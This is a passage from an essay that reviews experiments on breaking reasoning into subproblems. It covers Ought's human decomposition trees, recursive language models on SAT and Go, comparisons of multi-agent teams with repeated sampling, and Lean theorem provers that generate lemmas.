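The players in a relay work in a chain rather than a tree. Only one person works at a time, everyone can read the whole problem, and nobody answers a subquestion in isolation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the work grows exponentially when people divide a search. It resembles the relay in Hubinger's proof, but Hubinger's nodes follow a fixed rule, while these players first had to work out what the next step was. The players pruned the search using what they already knew about mathematics and programming, and their notes conveyed only some of that knowledge.

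Notes can also hurt performance. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment in which people took turns improving a tool, and each could pass only limited information to the next. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because that person stopped experimenting too soon. Reasoners in a tree run the same risk when they share heuristics.

### Ought's trees of people

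Ought first ran experiments in which people split a task into easier tasks, passed these to others and combined the results. It moved away from this approach in March 2019. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that dividing any task of interesting complexity this way had turned out to need "extremely large trees of work". The document gives no figures, but it reports Ought's own experience. Ought also reasoned that if experts can already produce good answers, it makes more sense to use those answers and divide only the work of evaluating them.

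The new experiments used reviews of music albums. A judge had to decide which of two answers about a review was right, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read it all, and one of them was trying to convince the judge of the wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Since the experts could disagree about the answers to these too, each question went to a new judge, who could ask up to six more. If every judge asked all six, there would be 1,296 judges four levels below the first.

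Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. In one tree, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the top-level question. People also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought planned to give the same question to several of them and take a vote. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the strategies they tried suited only this game, and Ought's staff struggled to find better ones. This is some support for Wentworth's claim that people find it hard to discover good ways to divide a problem.

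To get trees to finish, Ought let the two experts agree on one path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This saves work in the same way as debate. The experts, who had read the whole review, therefore pruned the tree, rather than the judges with short contexts.

These failures are weak evidence against HCH, because a few dozen people with neither stored answers nor a trained model to handle the easy questions are a poor imitation of it. No suitable model existed in 2019. Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break down estimation problems such as how many cells a tiny frog has, but its steps matched those of people only 15 percent of the time. Later researchers had much better models.

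### Models trained to backtrack

Yang and colleagues, who proved that recursion lets a model with short contexts carry out exponentially long computations, also tested recursion on SAT. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to search by calling itself. Each call receives the whole problem, the values chosen so far and the clauses that remain. If the remaining clauses already determine the answer, the call returns yes or no. Otherwise it gives one more variable a value and calls itself on the smaller problem, and if that fails, it tries the opposite value. In the earlier example with three clauses, it would try x = true, find the contradiction and switch to x = false.

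The problems were formulas rewritten as short stories. The model trained on easy and medium problems, with at most 30 clauses and 15 variables. The test used 100 new problems at each level, including hard ones with 31 to 50 clauses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
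| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Recursive model, 3B | 98 | 95 | 64 |

The hard score of 64 percent is probably better than chance, since the margin of error with 100 problems is about 9 points. If the model guesses whenever it fails to complete a search correctly, that score would mean it completes about 28 percent of the hard searches, compared with 90 percent of the medium ones.

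The recursive model had trained on this kind of problem, while the other models in the table, which date from 2024 and 2025, received only a prompt. The comparison doesn't include a non-recursive model with the same training, so it can't separate the effect of recursion from that of training.

The recursive model learned from traces of a standard backtracking algorithm, so it did not discover how to search either. Its pruning comes from that algorithm's rule for spotting contradictions, which a call can apply because it can read the entire formula. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can carry out a known search method in short contexts, but not that a tree of calls can work out which branches to skip without being taught a rule. Even with short contexts, the total amount of text grew rapidly with the size of the problem, as expected from the branching counts.

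A second experiment, on Go, makes a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model with only 3.18 million parameters to decide whether the player to move on a 4 × 4 board can force a win. Three versions of the model learned from the same traces, which an exact solver supplied. One version kept its whole chain of thought in a single context. Another, called PENCIL, also used a single context but could erase finished work and keep a summary. The recursive version examined each position in its own context and passed back only "win" or "lose".

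| Version | Whole search correct, usual length (%) | Whole search correct, longer than in training (%) | Longest context at the usual length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4 | 1.0 | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0 | 5.6 | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8 | 38.5 | 54 |

At the usual length, all three named the right winner more than 96 percent of the time, because on such a small board a model can often reach the right answer through a shortcut or a faulty search. The recursive version was better at getting every step right. Since one error spoils a whole search, small differences in reliability have large effects. If the longer searches all had a thousand steps, a score of 38.5 percent would correspond to about one error in 1,050 steps, and a score of 1 percent to about one in 220. Here again the pruning came from the solver, and the model learned from its traces when it had seen enough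 positions to stop.

Seeing less may help by removing misleading clues. A follow-up paper by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, uses expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Suppose that in every training example the final answer equaled the innermost result. A model that sees all the steps could learn to copy that result, and here it would answer 4. The recursive model can't make this mistake at the top level, because the context there contains the 6 and the 1 but not the 4.

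Given enough data, ordinary models caught up with recursive ones on test problems that resembled the training problems, but their performance collapsed on problems only modestly longer. The follow-up thus gives a reason for short contexts that is unrelated to how much a person can read. But the benefit depends on someone being able to solve each subproblem from its description alone. The engineer whose team fixed a laser problem by changing the algorithm described a case where this condition fails.

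### Tasks that divide cheaply

Many experiments that prompt a model to divide its work use tasks that involve no search. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to pick out one letter from each word in a list. For the second letters of "tree", "node" and "path", the answer is "r o a". The model decided whether to split the list, answered each piece separately with no record of the larger task, and merged the results.

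For short lists, splitting did not help. It overtook the alternatives between 20 and 50 words when the prompt contained examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 words when the examples came from other tasks. The alternatives used about as much computation as splitting, because the researchers let them answer several times and had the model choose the most consistent answer. In a second task, the model replaced each word with its length and reversed the list, so one piece of the work depended on another. Splitting overtook the alternatives between five and seven words in that task. In both tasks, the work grows in proportion to the list's length and every piece contributes to the answer, so no piece can be pruned.

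*Recursive Language Models*, whose method stores a long text outside the context, tested recursion on texts that were harder to divide. In the OOLONG task, the model must classify nearly every line of a text and combine the results. In a harder version, it must compare nearly all pairs of entries. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries, so the work is large but not exponential. At depth 0 in the table, the model can write code that processes the text but can't call itself. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths those calls can make further calls. Scores are out of 100.

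| Arrangement | GPT-5, lines | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, lines | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 kept improving with depth, while Qwen3-Coder did best at depth 1. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and deeper recursion gave it more chances to make them. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and also found that accuracy fell from depth 1 to depth 2. Run times grew steeply, in one comparison from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Wang blames overthinking, but unreliable calls could produce the same pattern. In either case, deep recursion has the advantage the theorems predict only if the model at each node is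 reliable enough.

One task in *Recursive Language Models* resembles a search. The model receives 1,000 documents and a question whose answer requires combining facts from a few of them. GPT-5 scored 88.0 percent at depth 0 and between 91.3 and 92.0 percent with recursive calls, so the calls added little. The models used what they already knew to decide which documents to examine. The search was therefore manageable mostly because of the model's training and its ability to run code over the whole collection.

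### When the model must find the division itself

In another experiment, *Recursive Language Models* tested GPT-5.2 on problems whose subproblems depend on one another. The model worked on them in three ways: directly, with code and recursive calls, and with both plus hints about how to divide each problem.

| Subject | Directly (%) | With recursion (%) | With recursion and hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
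| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

On mathematics and computer science problems, the model did much worse with recursion until people told it how to divide the problems. With that help, it did somewhat better than without recursion. Wentworth would expect this, because the pieces were manageable and the hard part was finding them. The result comes from one model on one benchmark, and newer models may need fewer hints.

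The good results in logic and chess may not be due to divided search. A model that can write and run code can have an ordinary program try the possibilities, and the scores don't separate what the code achieved from what the recursive calls added. If the results came mostly from the code, the pruning came from algorithms the model had learned about in training.

### Teams of models and repeated attempts

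A team of agents may also beat a single agent simply because it makes more calls to the model. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), an agent that takes k steps makes on the order of k calls, while n agents working under a coordinator for r rounds make on the order of r × n × k. With ten steps, five agents and three rounds, the team makes about 150 calls and the single agent makes about ten. The single agent might also do better if it could make 15 times as many calls.

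Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined how teams of models compared with single models in nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single model that answered only once. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine its answers. On average, teams scored about 4 percentage points below single models that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

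In one of these studies, Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from the effect of using several copies of a model. Five copies answered each question, discussed it and answered again. One copy alone was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a vote on the five first answers was right 74.7 percent of the time. The answer after the discussion was right 71.5 percent of the time, which is better than one copy but worse than the vote without discussion.

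Discussion lowers accuracy when it misleads more agents than it corrects. If a round of discussion corrects 30 percent of the agents who were wrong and misleads 15 percent of those who were right, accuracy falls whenever it starts above 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15), or about 67 percent. Discussion is therefore more likely to lower the accuracy of a good model than of a poor one.

Agents can learn new facts from each other only when they have different evidence, although talking may help them think even when they have all read the same material. Suppose three people each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them together know nothing about the answer, but all three can work it out. Sceptics about HCH worry about this situation, in which no partial result looks promising.

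Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested an open-weight model on a task where different agents held different evidence. Debate did better than pooling independent answers, which took less compute, but worse than a version in which the agents received mismatched messages. It also did worse than guessing among the four options, so the agents may have been too weak to use the evidence at all.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts. When both could use the same number of thinking tokens, a single agent did at least as well as a team. They argue that a message can lose information from its source but can't add any, so a reasoner who makes perfect use of everything in one context has the advantage. A team can catch up when the single agent uses its context badly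 or when the team uses more computation. GPT-5 is an extreme example of a model using its context badly, since it scored 0.1 on comparing pairs even with the whole text in its context.

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about how to organise a search that a model can't complete alone. Repeated sampling works only if each attempt has a reasonable chance of success, which a random guess in the chain of ten choices does not. If five attempts are enough to match a team, the model's training has already pruned most of the search.

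### Provers that write their own lemmas

Formal theorem proving combines a real search problem with an exact check. Several recent systems ask a model for lemmas and then prove each one separately, much as Vaniver imagined. They divide a problem only when they have to. In *Hilbert* (2025), a model called the Prover first tries to prove the whole theorem in Lean. If it fails, a second model, the Reasoner, takes over:

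1. It writes five search queries, which the system uses to find relevant theorems in Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean.
2. It writes an informal proof, then turns it into a Lean sketch in which every intermediate claim has a placeholder instead of a proof.
3. It turns each claim into a separate theorem, together with whatever context the claim needs from the original problem and earlier claims.
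4. The system replaces each placeholder with a reference to the theorem that proves it.

Mathlib works like the manual described earlier. If a node doesn't know which entry to look for, one option is to search by meaning.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar method for proving that programs are correct. The system divides a claim again if it is still too hard, but stops before failed branches can use unlimited computation. This limit is necessary because a branch may have no proof to find.

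The instructions in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) illustrate which divisions require a search. To prove "P and Q", the model proves P and Q as separate lemmas, which is like adding up two halves of a list. To prove "P or Q", it must choose which one to prove, and to show that something exists, it must find an example. To prove an equation A = D, it can look for intermediate expressions B and C and prove A = B, B = C and C = D. In the last three cases, the model must search and recognise a good choice before anyone has tried it.

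*Goedel-Code-Prover* also requires the model to write a complete proof of the main theorem from its lemmas before proving the lemmas. Lean can therefore check the aggregator first. For example, it can confirm that A = B, B = C and C = D together imply A = D. But this check passes even if B and C are not equal, and the system may then spend a long time trying to prove a false lemma. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) goes further and instructs the model to make the final combination as trivial as possible and put all the logic in the lemmas. This makes the node's own job easier by leaving the hard part to the nodes below.

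A model can also reject a plan before the system starts searching for a proof based on it. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a model reads the theorem, an informal plan and a list of available theorems. It estimates how hard each step would be to prove in Lean and flags those that are too hard and need splitting. This judgement is a heuristic, so the model may reject a plan that would have worked.

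In all these systems, a trained model does most of the pruning. In the earlier example of a proof search, a model that kept only its first choice at each goal, and was right 80 percent of the time, found the whole proof 4 percent of the time. If it could recognise each failure and make up to three independent attempts at each goal, that would rise to about 89 percent. Lean can detect failures in finished proofs, but it can't show whether an unproved lemma is false or merely difficult.

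The provers also don't impose the context limit that worries the sceptics. The model that chooses the lemmas reads the full theorem, which is usually short, and can draw on what it learned about mathematics in training. Most of the nodes below it see only their own lemma and a little context, but by then the first model has already made the choice that needed insight. These provers support the view that a model can learn the knowledge that guides a search in training, and they show how a tree can use that knowledge, but they don't show that reasoners who lack it could produce it by asking one another short questions.

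### Mathematical discoveries in 2026

If the proofs are correct, the faster 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 are far more impressive than anything in these experiments. They are much harder to interpret, though, because a finished proof doesn't record the search that led to it. A single model might have followed one promising approach through a long context, relying on its training to prune the alternatives. Or thousands of copies might have tried different approaches and discarded nearly all of them, so that a large search made up for what training lacked. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how many attempts failed, what each call to the model could read, and whether a person or a model chose the lemmas.
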